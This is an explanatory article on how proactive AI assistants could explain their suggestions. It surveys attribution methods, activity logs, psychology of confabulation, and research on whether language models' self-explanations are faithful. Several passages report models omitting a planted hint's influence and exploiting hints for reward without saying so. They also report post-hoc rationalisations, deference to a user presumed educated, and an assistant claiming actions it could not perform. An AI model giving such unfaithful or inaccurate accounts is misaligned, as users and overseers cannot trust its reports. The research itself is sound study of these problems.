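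The problem gets worse with more duplicates. Suppose ten items mention the marathon, including the race registration and several newsletters, and any one of them is enough to support the inference. Each item then makes a difference only when the random selection leaves out the other nine, which happens one time in 512. Its weight is therefore 1/512, while its Shapley value is 1/10. In the real method, each extra mention can shift the probabilities a little, so the weights would probably not fall this low. Still, each item will appear to matter less as more items mention the marathon.

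Later methods mostly reduce the computation needed. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel), presented in 2025, makes removing one item at a time more than 300 times faster, partly by using a smaller model in place of the large one. But it approximates the test that gave the memory and the chat zero each, so it has the same weakness. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the model's attention weights, numbers that govern how much each part of the input feeds into the next word. They train their method on the results of removals so that it learns which of these numbers indicate real influence. It then does about as well on new answers as methods that need many removals, with far less computation.

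Removing items by topic may be the most practical improvement for a personal assistant. With everything about the marathon removed, a single rerun would no longer produce the Friday suggestion. The explanation could then be "Ten items in your account mention a marathon; without them, I would not have suggested this route." This also suits the user's goal, which is to correct the assumption that she still runs, not the wording of a particular newsletter.

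Context attribution methods measure which sources made a given text likely. To explain why an assistant sent an unrequested message, the tester has to measure which sources made it likely to send any message at all. For example, the assistant might send a message because the user's calendar is empty, but base nearly all of the wording on a mention of a marathon.

The company could limit such tests to answers that someone asks it to explain, which would take much less computation than testing every answer. But it would have to keep an exact copy of what the model had read, which is a real loss of privacy when that includes sensitive mail.

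### A log of actions is not a reason

In Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*, Samir Ahmed, who leads the work on dots, presents the activity view as transparency into what a dot is doing, whether on its own initiative or at the user's request. That is a fair description of a log. For the television, it might contain these entries:

> 08:10 Found your TV for $300 less.
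> 08:11 Read the shop's price-match policy.
> 08:14 Drafted a refund request. Waiting for your approval.

Anyone can supply the missing reason, since hardly anybody objects to getting $300 back. Ahmed's own dot is harder to explain. It has learned which playgrounds suit his two-year-old son and that his wife prefers matcha, and it suggests a family outing every Sunday. Its log might look like this:

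> 07:30 Checked the weather for Sunday.
> 07:32 Searched for playgrounds nearby.
> 07:40 Sent a suggestion.

Even if every entry were true, Ahmed would not know why the dot chose this playground over another, or why it concluded that the family wanted an outing. It may have inferred that from a pattern in his weekends or from a complaint he once made about a boring Sunday.

A log has one advantage over a source list because it reports events that the user can check. If an entry reads "Drafted a refund request," the user can look for the draft. But the log has this advantage only if the software that carries out the action writes the entry. Gumbo claimed to have scheduled reminders without any way to do so, and a log written by a language model could contain the same kind of error.

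If developers added a reason to each entry, such as "Sent a suggestion because you had no plans", the first half would be a record and the second half a model's interpretation, but both would have the same typeface and timestamp. ICEE's explanations of the CALO office assistant had a better basis because they came from a record of the task. Similarly, when a dot decides to write, it could record what it had read and which instruction it was following. That record would not prove that each item mattered, but it would give a tester the information needed to check.

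### How dots choose, and who might pay

An OpenAI spokesperson told Digiday in general terms that a dot starts with the user's task and the information it has about her preferences. For shopping, it might compare price, availability and reviews with her budget, and for news it looks for relevant and reliable sources. The spokesperson did not disclose how much weight each signal gets. If a language model makes the comparison, there may be no fixed weights to disclose. Lumière differed in this respect because experts had entered every probability. OpenAI could still publish the instructions the model receives.

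OpenAI has said more about what limits a dot's actions. Users can set rules, such as no sending emails without permission, and must approve each purchase. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. A user could know about all of these controls without learning why a dot offered something.

When OpenAI announced the December release, it reported that dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given. In Horvitz's terms, this changed part of the decision rule, the boundary between asking and acting. Users will notice fewer questions, but an activity view has no obvious place to explain why.

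A dot's user model is also harder to inspect than ChatGPT's memory. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot begins with context from ChatGPT memory and then learns how the user likes to work. The dot also keeps notes about the user, but Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the day after the launch, that users could not view or edit its individual memories. The woman with the injured knee could correct ChatGPT's memory of the marathon but be unable to see whether her dot had made its own note of it.

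Advertising could add a cause that is not in her data. OpenAI says that it does not use information from a dot, including its notes and anything it reads in connected apps, to target ads. That statement does not address whether advertisers may one day pay to influence what a dot recommends. On this, the spokesperson told Digiday only that OpenAI was "focused on the organic experience" before considering ad placements.

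Suppose OpenAI did sell such placements and a café bought one. Ahmed's dot suggests that café for Sunday and lists as its source a note that his wife likes matcha. The note is real, and without it the dot might have suggested an ice cream parlour. But six cafés in the area serve matcha, and the dot chose this one because it had paid. The source list omits the payment, just as Facebook's explanations omitted other attributes when they named only the most common one.

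Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst at Sonata Insights, expects ads aimed at AI agents to appear starting in 2027. She argues that if OpenAI sells placements in dots, it should have to disclose the incentives behind an ad shown to an agent. That disclosure would need to appear with the recommendation, because a list of the user's own chats and emails wouldn't show the payment.

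## Experiments on asking a model why it answered as it did

ChatGPT's source list and a dot's activity log don't show why the assistant made a suggestion, but the user can always ask. The reply is a self-explanation, which is a language model's account, in words, of its own output. Models rarely decline to give one. Researchers have been testing for several years whether these accounts are true, and psychologists began testing people's accounts of themselves much earlier.

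### People who gave reasons that could not be right

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

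They also discuss a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier supplied the cause of people's behavior himself. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord moving. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless, before he gave the real one. All of them credited the twirling and said the moving cord had not helped.

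Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices by applying a general theory about what usually causes such choices, not by observing the actual causes. In one of their studies, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had made the scene more moving. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. On this view, people give the right reason when the real cause is also the one anybody would guess.

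Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked 120 people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. In the swapped rounds, their reasons were as confident and detailed as those for their real choices. Some cited a feature that only the rejected face had, so it can't have been why they chose the other face.

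Newer work casts doubt on whether these people missed the swaps. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran computer versions of the experiment with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after a swap whether or not the participant reported it. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people see the swap but hesitate to say so. A wider pupil doesn't prove that a participant knew what had happened, but at least some may have been playing along rather than confabulating.

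*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking study as evidence against introspection are mistaken about what introspection is about. For example, a shopper might know that one pair felt softer to her without knowing that its position made it feel that way.

### What carries over to language models

These studies support the modest conclusion that a model's fluent, confident reason for an answer is no evidence that it observed what caused the answer. Nisbett and Wilson's theory also suggests how a model could produce such a reason without observing anything. Its training text contains many explanations of why somebody recommended a concert, so it is likely to write "Because you bought tickets to one" whether or not the receipt had any effect.

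The studies don't show that models make mistakes for the same reasons as people. Embarrassment may keep a participant from mentioning a swapped photograph, but it is a poor explanation for a similar omission by a model.

Models are also easier to test than people, because a researcher can give a model the same question twice with one change. Nisbett and Wilson could not have a shopper repeat her choice as if she had never seen the stockings, so they had to infer the effect of position from the choices of a whole group. Many models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer. This text becomes part of the model's input as it continues to write, so it can help produce the answer, whereas the shopper gave her reason after she had chosen.

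### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the modern version of Maier's experiment to Turpin and colleagues. In 2023 they added features to prompts to push models towards a particular answer, such as a pattern in the positions of the answers or an opinion attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought didn't mention the features. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent of the time.

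Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced by the hint. Young then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain of thought showed that the answer depended on the hint.

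In the 10,276 influenced cases that it judged, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time. Individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint made nearly as much difference:

| What the hint told the model | Share of influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in a previous conversation | 35.5% |
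| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags around the question give this as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% |

Models acknowledged the hints that involved breaking rules most often and those that applied social pressure least often.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this experiment, almost twice the 39 per cent it scored in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Such scores therefore depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and do not measure the chance that an assistant will tell the truth.

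Users often see only the final answer, where models acknowledge the hint less often than in the chain of thought. A cruder count, based on keywords, found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. These numbers are limited evidence for that, since the final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short and leave out most of the reasoning. Whatever the cause, users who see only the final answer are often not told about the hint.

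### What silence shows, and what a mention shows

Suppose a model switches its answer because of the professor, then derives the new answer from the laws of chemistry without mentioning him. Its explanation leaves out the reason it switched. The researcher can be fairly sure the professor caused the switch because the model gave a different answer when the prompt didn't mention him, and Young used the least random setting to reduce switches that happen by chance.

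If the model mentions the professor, it passes, but the experiment has checked only one cause. For example, a tester might plant the receipt for the metal concert in a mailbox, and the assistant might begin to suggest metal concerts. It explains, "You bought tickets in March, and you often play rock while you work." The explanation counts as faithful because it mentions the planted purchase, even though the assistant could have made up the remark about rock.

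Mentioning a hint is also different from admitting that the answer depended on it. Young scored the same chains of thought with a second method, which began by searching for telltale phrases. For the professor hint, this method found acknowledgments in 97.3 per cent of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 found them in 53.9 per cent. A search for phrases will count "the professor thinks it is B, but let me work it out" as an acknowledgment, even if the model then presents its own working as the only reason for its answer.

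A model's explanation of its answer can also differ from its chain of thought. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested models by inserting a sentence into their chain of thought that told them to leave out an expected answer. One such sentence said to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The inserted sentences changed what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose them. An assistant could therefore have the real reason in its chain of thought and still give the user a different one.

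### Is an account that omits the hint false or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful just because it omits the hint. A model performs an enormous number of operations, and any account in ordinary sentences has to leave most of them out. An account that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete but accurate in what it includes.

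Researchers gave hints to three small models, and the usual test classed at least 80 per cent of the resulting chains of thought as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the chains that had failed. In one, they replaced the entire chain with three dots, which changed the model's answer in over 20 per cent of cases in many of the set-ups, and in up to 60 per cent for one model. In another, they altered the model itself so that it unlearned a single step of the reasoning. For the model with the 60 per cent result, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

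Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. They found that the reasoning could carry part of the effect without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write down facts that favour his answer, and those facts might then lead it to that answer.

This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the model's answer. But it can still mislead someone who reads it as an explanation. When the model argues for the professor's answer without mentioning him, the reader can't see why it argued for that answer.

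To separate omission by chance from something more systematic, the researchers had each model answer the same question 128 times. They kept the *n* answers that followed the hint and counted the *c* whose reasoning mentioned it. The probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen answers mentions the hint is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over the questions, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If one answer in ten mentions the hint, for example, a sample of five has a 1 − 126/252 = 0.5 chance of including it.

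With 16 samples and the professor hint, this probability came close to 0.9 for Google's gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint was hidden in tags or marked with black squares, extra samples hardly raised it. Zaman and Srivastava's explanation therefore fits some omissions of the hint well and others badly. The assistant's user also gets only one explanation, so she cannot know that another attempt would have mentioned the receipt.

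### Explanations that help others predict the model

Planted hints can reveal that an explanation leaves something out, but they can't measure how much a reader learns from the rest of it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures this through simulatability, which is how well someone can predict what the system does on other inputs after reading its explanation.

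In their experiment, a model answers a question about, say, a patient's risk of heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer. It then predicts how the first model will answer a question about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Let *A*₀ be the share of correct predictions without the explanation and *A*₁ the share with it. The simulatability gain is *A*₁ − *A*₀, and the normalised gain is

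NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

the gain as a fraction of the largest gain possible. It is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes predictions worse.

For the concert assistant, a tester could make 100 copies of the user's data, each with one or two changes. Some have a gift note on the ticket order, others a busy Saturday or a receipt for jazz instead of metal. The tester runs the assistant on every copy. Suppose that a predictor who knows only the original suggestion foresees the assistant's behaviour correctly in 70 copies:

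| What the predictor reads | Correct predictions | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 of 100 | | |
| "The receipt is my only evidence, and I wrote because you're free on Saturday" | 79 of 100 | +9 points | 9/30 = 0.30 |
| "You searched for weekend plans and often play rock" | 64 of 100 | −6 points | −6/30 = −0.20 |

The explanation about rock does harm because it leads the predictor to expect a metal concert even in the copies without the receipt.

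Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five models as predictors. Explanations improved predictions for every model tested. The improvement ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent when normalised. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

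The researchers also tested whether a model explains itself better than an outsider could, by comparing its explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped predictors more, even when the other model was stronger. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar comparison with the Updike scene, but in their study, students who had not read the passage did as well as those who had.

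Mayne and colleagues attribute the improvement in predictions to privileged access to self-knowledge. That is possible, but a more modest explanation is that the model has a good general theory of its own habits, such as giving a lot of weight to age, without detecting what happened in the case at hand. Such a theory would improve predictions on average but could still lead to the wrong reason for a particular suggestion.

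### What the remaining wrong predictions mean

A predictor may still be wrong after reading an accurate explanation, if the explanation is too short or the predictor misapplies it. Each model also answered each question only once, so some of its answers may have differed by chance, and no explanation could have predicted those.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong prediction. This happened in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the smallest models did worst. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue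 again.

Mayne and colleagues found only weak evidence that models hide biases their developers have trained them not to express. When models guessed people's incomes, a change in education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. The researchers think that models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use the facts that matter most. This is a problem for an assistant because those are the facts the user most wants to hear about.

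### Asking what would have changed the answer

Some self-explanations can be tested directly. If the assistant claims "Without the receipt, I would have made no suggestion", a tester can remove the receipt and see whether the assistant still makes a suggestion. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested claims of this kind with ten open models from two older families.

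A model first classified a text, for example as a positive or negative film review. The researchers then asked it to edit the text as little as possible so that it would give the new version the opposite label. They put the edited text back into the same model and recorded how often the label changed. Each doubling in model size raised that rate by about 12 percentage points.

The researchers also tried a prompt that asked the model to name the key evidence behind its label before editing the text. The edits became smaller and closer to the passages that human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the model's own label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt made the accounts look better to people but describe the model's behaviour less well. They did not ask readers how convincing the accounts were, so "better" here means closer to what people would have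 marked.

A developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the developer requires the concert assistant to quote the most relevant item in the mailbox whenever it explains itself. It will quote the receipt because a person would find it relevant. If a newsletter about the band actually prompted the suggestion, quoting the receipt would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

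Self-explanations may work better as a guide to what to test than as explanations in their own right. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether pairs of records, such as two descriptions of a camera, referred to the same thing, and which details had decided the answer. The self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Methods that changed the records and reran the model were much more trustworthy, but they needed a great many runs. Teofili and colleagues therefore used the self-explanations to choose which details to test first, which gave results comparable to the full methods while reducing computation by up to a factor of ten.

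The concert assistant could do the same. If it names the receipt, the company can start by removing the receipt and rerunning the system, instead of working through forty emails. The company uses the model's account only to choose what to test first, and the user gets an explanation that has passed a test.

### Do the tests suit self-explanations at all?

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) argues that tests of faithfulness rely on three assumptions, identified by Jacovi and Goldberg, and that language models violate all three.

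- **Two models that give the same predictions reason in the same way, and vice versa.** The same language model can give different answers, and different explanations, each time it runs.
- **A model treats similar inputs similarly if its reasoning is similar.** Removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so what looks like a similar input to a person may not be one to the model.
- **Each part of the input contributes separately, and some parts matter more than others.** A language model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. It may still call a review positive after someone has deleted every word that expresses a feeling.

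They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer. They would rather judge self-explanations by whether people can act on them. A doctor, for example, could weigh them as arguments before making her own diagnosis.

These difficulties are real, and the problem of varying answers applies directly to Mayne and colleagues, who ran each question once. But most of them are reasons to improve the tests rather than abandon them. Researchers can repeat each question unchanged and measure how often the answer varies. If a comma changes the answer, a faithful explanation has to account for that. And if a model names certain words as its reason but gives the same answer without them, the explanation has failed, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept.

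Herrewijnen and colleagues' argument is also weakest against simulatability, which they set aside in a footnote. A predictor doesn't need to assume that each fact contributes separately. Mayne and colleagues changed up to two facts at a time, partly to capture how facts interact. They took their variants from real records, which avoids the odd artificial inputs that Herrewijnen and colleagues worry about.

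A test of usefulness also cannot replace a test of faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A doctor can check a model's argument against the patient, so it may help her even if the model reached its conclusion some other way. But the woman with the concert tickets wants to know what to correct. If the assistant cites her weekend searches when it actually relied on something else, deleting them won't stop it from suggesting metal concerts.

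### Prompting and training for better accounts

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied models that compare two summaries of a document and explain which is better. They changed only the labels that stated what kind of system had written each summary, and this influenced both the verdicts and the explanations. They then had the model write notes on each summary, with supporting passages, and locked the notes before it gave any scores or chose a winner. This made the judgments considerably more stable when the labels changed.

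This need not conflict with the finding of Kalyvas and colleagues, who also asked for the evidence first but got less faithful accounts, because the two groups measured different things. Locking the notes kept an irrelevant label from swaying the result. This is useful, and an assistant that locked its notes about the receipt before deciding whether to write couldn't revise them afterwards to suit the decision, though the notes still might not contain the real reason.

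Training might change more than prompting can, but the results so far are mixed. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that rewarding a model for correct outcomes made its reasoning somewhat more faithful, but progress then stalled. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in under 2 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues did better by training models directly for consistent reasoning, which narrowed the gap between their stated reasoning and their real process.

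But any such reward can go wrong. Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers may end up training models to mention hints instead of reporting what influenced them. An assistant trained that way might pass the planted-hint test by listing every email it had retrieved.

### From exam questions to guesses about a user

Most of these experiments give the model a task very different from a proactive assistant's. The questions have four options or two labels, and the researcher knows exactly what text the model received. The concert assistant uses a year of mail to choose from countless possible suggestions, or to make none. Its explanation also has to cover why it wrote on that Thursday, a decision that multiple-choice questions don't involve.

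Some of Mayne and colleagues' tasks come closer, since the model must infer something about a person from a profile. In one, the model predicts whether an employee will soon leave her job, given facts such as her age, salary and commute. This resembles an inference about a user, except that the whole profile fits into a few sentences and the person described has no chance to object.

None of the experiments used a stored fact about the user as the hidden influence. The closest was Young's hint about a previous conversation, since an assistant with a memory also reads text about earlier events. Models acknowledged that hint least often, in 35.5 per cent of cases. However, it concerned the model's own earlier answer, not the user's tastes, so the figure may not apply to stored facts about users. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of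 harmful hints but under 2 per cent of helpful ones. If models treat a user's saved preferences like helpful hints, they may use them without mentioning them.

A researcher could test this by extending Zhang and colleagues' comparison of an assistant's answers with and without a stored memory. Whenever the memory changes the answer, the researcher would ask the assistant, "Why did you suggest this?" Adding a useless hint, as Maier did, would make the test stricter. The researcher could plant a playlist of metal songs alongside the receipt for the metal concert, after checking that the assistant makes the same suggestions with or without the playlist. An assistant that credits the playlist and leaves out the receipt would be doing what Maier's subjects did when they credited the twirling weight.

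## Reading a model's picture of the user from its internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's inner workings can look there for evidence of what it inferred about a user, instead of relying on the model's own account. Each layer of a language model represents every token of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. If the model treats the woman with the concert tickets as a heavy metal fan, some of these numbers must reflect that, even if it never writes the words "heavy metal".

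### The TalkTuner dashboard

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a chatbot's activations to show people what it had inferred about them. Their system, TalkTuner, showed the user's presumed age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a panel next to the chat. The chatbot was the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 2, which is small and long outdated by 2026 standards.

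Each reading came from a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise one attribute from activations. The team had little data from real users, so ChatGPT and Llama played users of different ages, genders, classes and levels of education. To take a reading, the program added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and recorded the activations at its last word. If *h* is that list of 5,120 numbers, the probe computes

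P(attribute) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*)),

where *w* gives each number a weight and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe labels the practice conversations correctly. The weights also define a direction, because shifting *h* along *w* raises the reading. In slides for a talk, Viégas (2024), one of the researchers, put the accuracy of the direction separating upper-class from lower-class users at 97 per cent.

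The panel updated as the conversation went on, and users who disagreed with a reading could pin the attribute to another value. The program then shifted the model's activations in the corresponding direction while the model wrote its reply. When the presumed status was set to low, for example, the chatbot planned cheaper trips.

Nineteen people tried the chatbot without the panel, with the panel as a display only, and with the controls. They appreciated seeing the readings, though some also found them uncomfortable. The panel helped them notice biased answers, and the controls made them feel more in charge. TalkTuner changed what the model had inferred and left the conversation as it was, so anyone who pinned a new value and asked again was running a small counterfactual test, which ChatGPT's Sources panel doesn't offer.

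The presumed attributes can affect more than tone. The forum post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* describes a follow-up with the same model, in which Llama solves a sum correctly and the user insists on a wrong answer. The model almost always accepted the wrong answer when its activations were set to represent an educated user, but usually kept its own when they were set to represent an uneducated one. If it then wrote "You're right, I made a mistake", nobody could tell from that sentence that the user's presumed education had made the difference.

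### Why a reading does not show a cause

In her talk, Viégas questioned whether the probes detect attributes of the user or only of the user's words. When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce", the probe gives the reading "wealthy", but it might give the same reading for a sentence about somebody else's Rolls-Royce. This distinction is crucial for the concert assistant because the tickets were for the user's brother.

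Even a probe that correctly reads an attribute of the user can't show that the model used it. Suppose the assistant's network had only two internal numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, which are both 1 when the mailbox contains the metal receipt and 0 when it doesn't. The later layers make the suggestion if 3*h*₁ + 0*h*₂ is greater than 2, so *h*₂ has no effect on it. A probe on *h*₂ will still identify the supposed metal fans perfectly.

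| Change to the activations | Reading of the probe on *h*₂ | 3*h*₁ + 0*h*₂ | Suggestion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Metal fan | 3 | Yes |
| Set *h*₂ to 0 | Not a fan | 3 | Yes |
| Set *h*₁ to 0 | Metal fan | 0 | No |

Only changing the numbers reveals which one matters. Wattenberg, Viégas and Chen (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You*, accordingly measure two effects separately: how the user's attributes change the representation, and how changing the representation changes the answer. For the concert, such a test would go like this:

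1. Run the assistant with and without the receipt, and check that the reading for "metal fan" changes.
2. Put the receipt back and remove the "metal fan" direction from the activations. If *v* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are *h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*.
3. Let the model continue, and see whether it still suggests the concert.
4. Repeat this with random directions, because almost any disturbance can change a model's output.

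Pushing the activations further towards "metal fan" would be a weaker test. If the model then suggested more metal, that would show it *can* respond to that direction, but it may not have done so on that Thursday. Removing the direction comes closer to answering her question, although a backup cause can still produce the metal suggestions and hide the direction's effect.

### User attributes in newer models

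In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied film recommendations from five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They generated pairs of conversations that differed only in cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, and ended each conversation with a request for five films. In conditions where the cues had a strong effect, pairs with larger differences in the model's activations also had larger differences in the recommended films, with correlations of up to 0.87.

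The researchers then removed the direction associated with a cue from three of the models. In Qwen3-8B, they removed the direction for race in conversations that also contained cues about age. At the strongest setting, which subtracts five times the component along that direction, the share of films associated with the user's race fell by about 13 percentage points. Removing a random direction made almost no difference. But the share of films associated with the user's age also fell, by about 10 points, so the direction was not specific to race. The result was cleaner in Mistral-7B, where removing the direction for gender cut the share of gender-associated films by 17 points and barely affected race-associated ones. Telling the models to ignore demographics had much less effect and sometimes made matters worse.

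This is good evidence that the direction influenced the recommendations, but it doesn't show that the models had inferred anyone's race or age, and Yan and colleagues don't claim it does. As with the Rolls-Royce problem, someone who talks about playgrounds may get films about playgrounds because of the topic.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to isolate what a model infers about its user, correctly or not. They use two copies of the same model. One processes a conversation, and a small trained component compresses its activations into 128 numbers. The other receives only a multiple-choice question, such as one about the user's income, and the 128 numbers, which a second trained component feeds into it. The researchers train the two components until the second copy's answers match those the model gives after processing the whole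 conversation. They did this for 13 attributes, including the user's emotional state and whether the user's intent is benign, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Their results suggest that probes trained on artificial examples can do poorly on natural conversations. In Llama 3.1, probes trained on stated cues scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar examples but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70. The comparison favours the second group, because the correct answer in a natural conversation was whatever the model itself had picked in the multiple-choice questions, and these probes had trained on such answers. Still, the first group's drop is large, and TalkTuner's probes may have the same weakness because they were also trained on invented users.

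Holmov and colleagues also changed the 128 numbers to move a user from one category to another. In Llama 3.1, this flipped 78 per cent of the model's answers about the attribute, compared with 21 per cent for the same technique on the raw activations and 13 per cent for random changes. Answers about the other attributes changed 37 per cent of the time, so a user who corrected the model's guess about her income on such a dashboard might also change its guess about her education. The 78 per cent figure covers questions about the user, which the method was trained on. Holmov and colleagues give only a few examples for ordinary requests, such as a film recommendation.

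Fewer studies cover larger models. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They judge what a model has inferred by how it behaves. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has treated her as living in Japan. The researchers trained a second model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the first model's activations. On real conversations, the decoder for the 8-billion-parameter model matched the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time and the gender implied by the model's behaviour 73 per cent of the time. The second figure matters more for explaining a suggestion, because a wrong guess about the user can still cause one.

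Choi and colleagues also asked the models about the user directly. The 70-billion-parameter model gave the user's gender correctly in 26 per cent of cases when it answered freely and 6 per cent when it had to choose from a list, while the decoder reached 47 per cent. The smaller model did much better when asked. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) also used probes, partly because earlier research had found that models do not report that they personalise their answers.

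Outsiders have to rely on behaviour to study the most capable models. *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user appears to be a particular AI researcher. Holmov and colleagues cite it as also finding that the models rarely mention recognising anyone.

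### How Claude added 36 and 59

In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 with the method they had traced inside the model. To trace it, they approximated the network with components that are easier to interpret, followed the influence of one component on the next, and suppressed some of them to check that the result changed as expected.

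Claude used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, and the other found that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

This is direct evidence of post-hoc rationalisation. A planted hint can show that an explanation left something out, but here Claude described steps that the researchers did not find in its calculation. Claude had presumably learned to add and to explain addition from different material, since people write down the school method but not the two paths. However, one short sum in one model can't show how often models do this, and a calculation that fits on paper is much easier to trace than a guess based on a year of mail.

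### Can a model detect its own activations?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested whether models have access to their own activations. He recorded the activations associated with a concept, added them to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. He could check its answer because he knew which concept he had added. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials when he used the most effective layer and injection strength. It almost never claimed to notice an injected thought when there was none.

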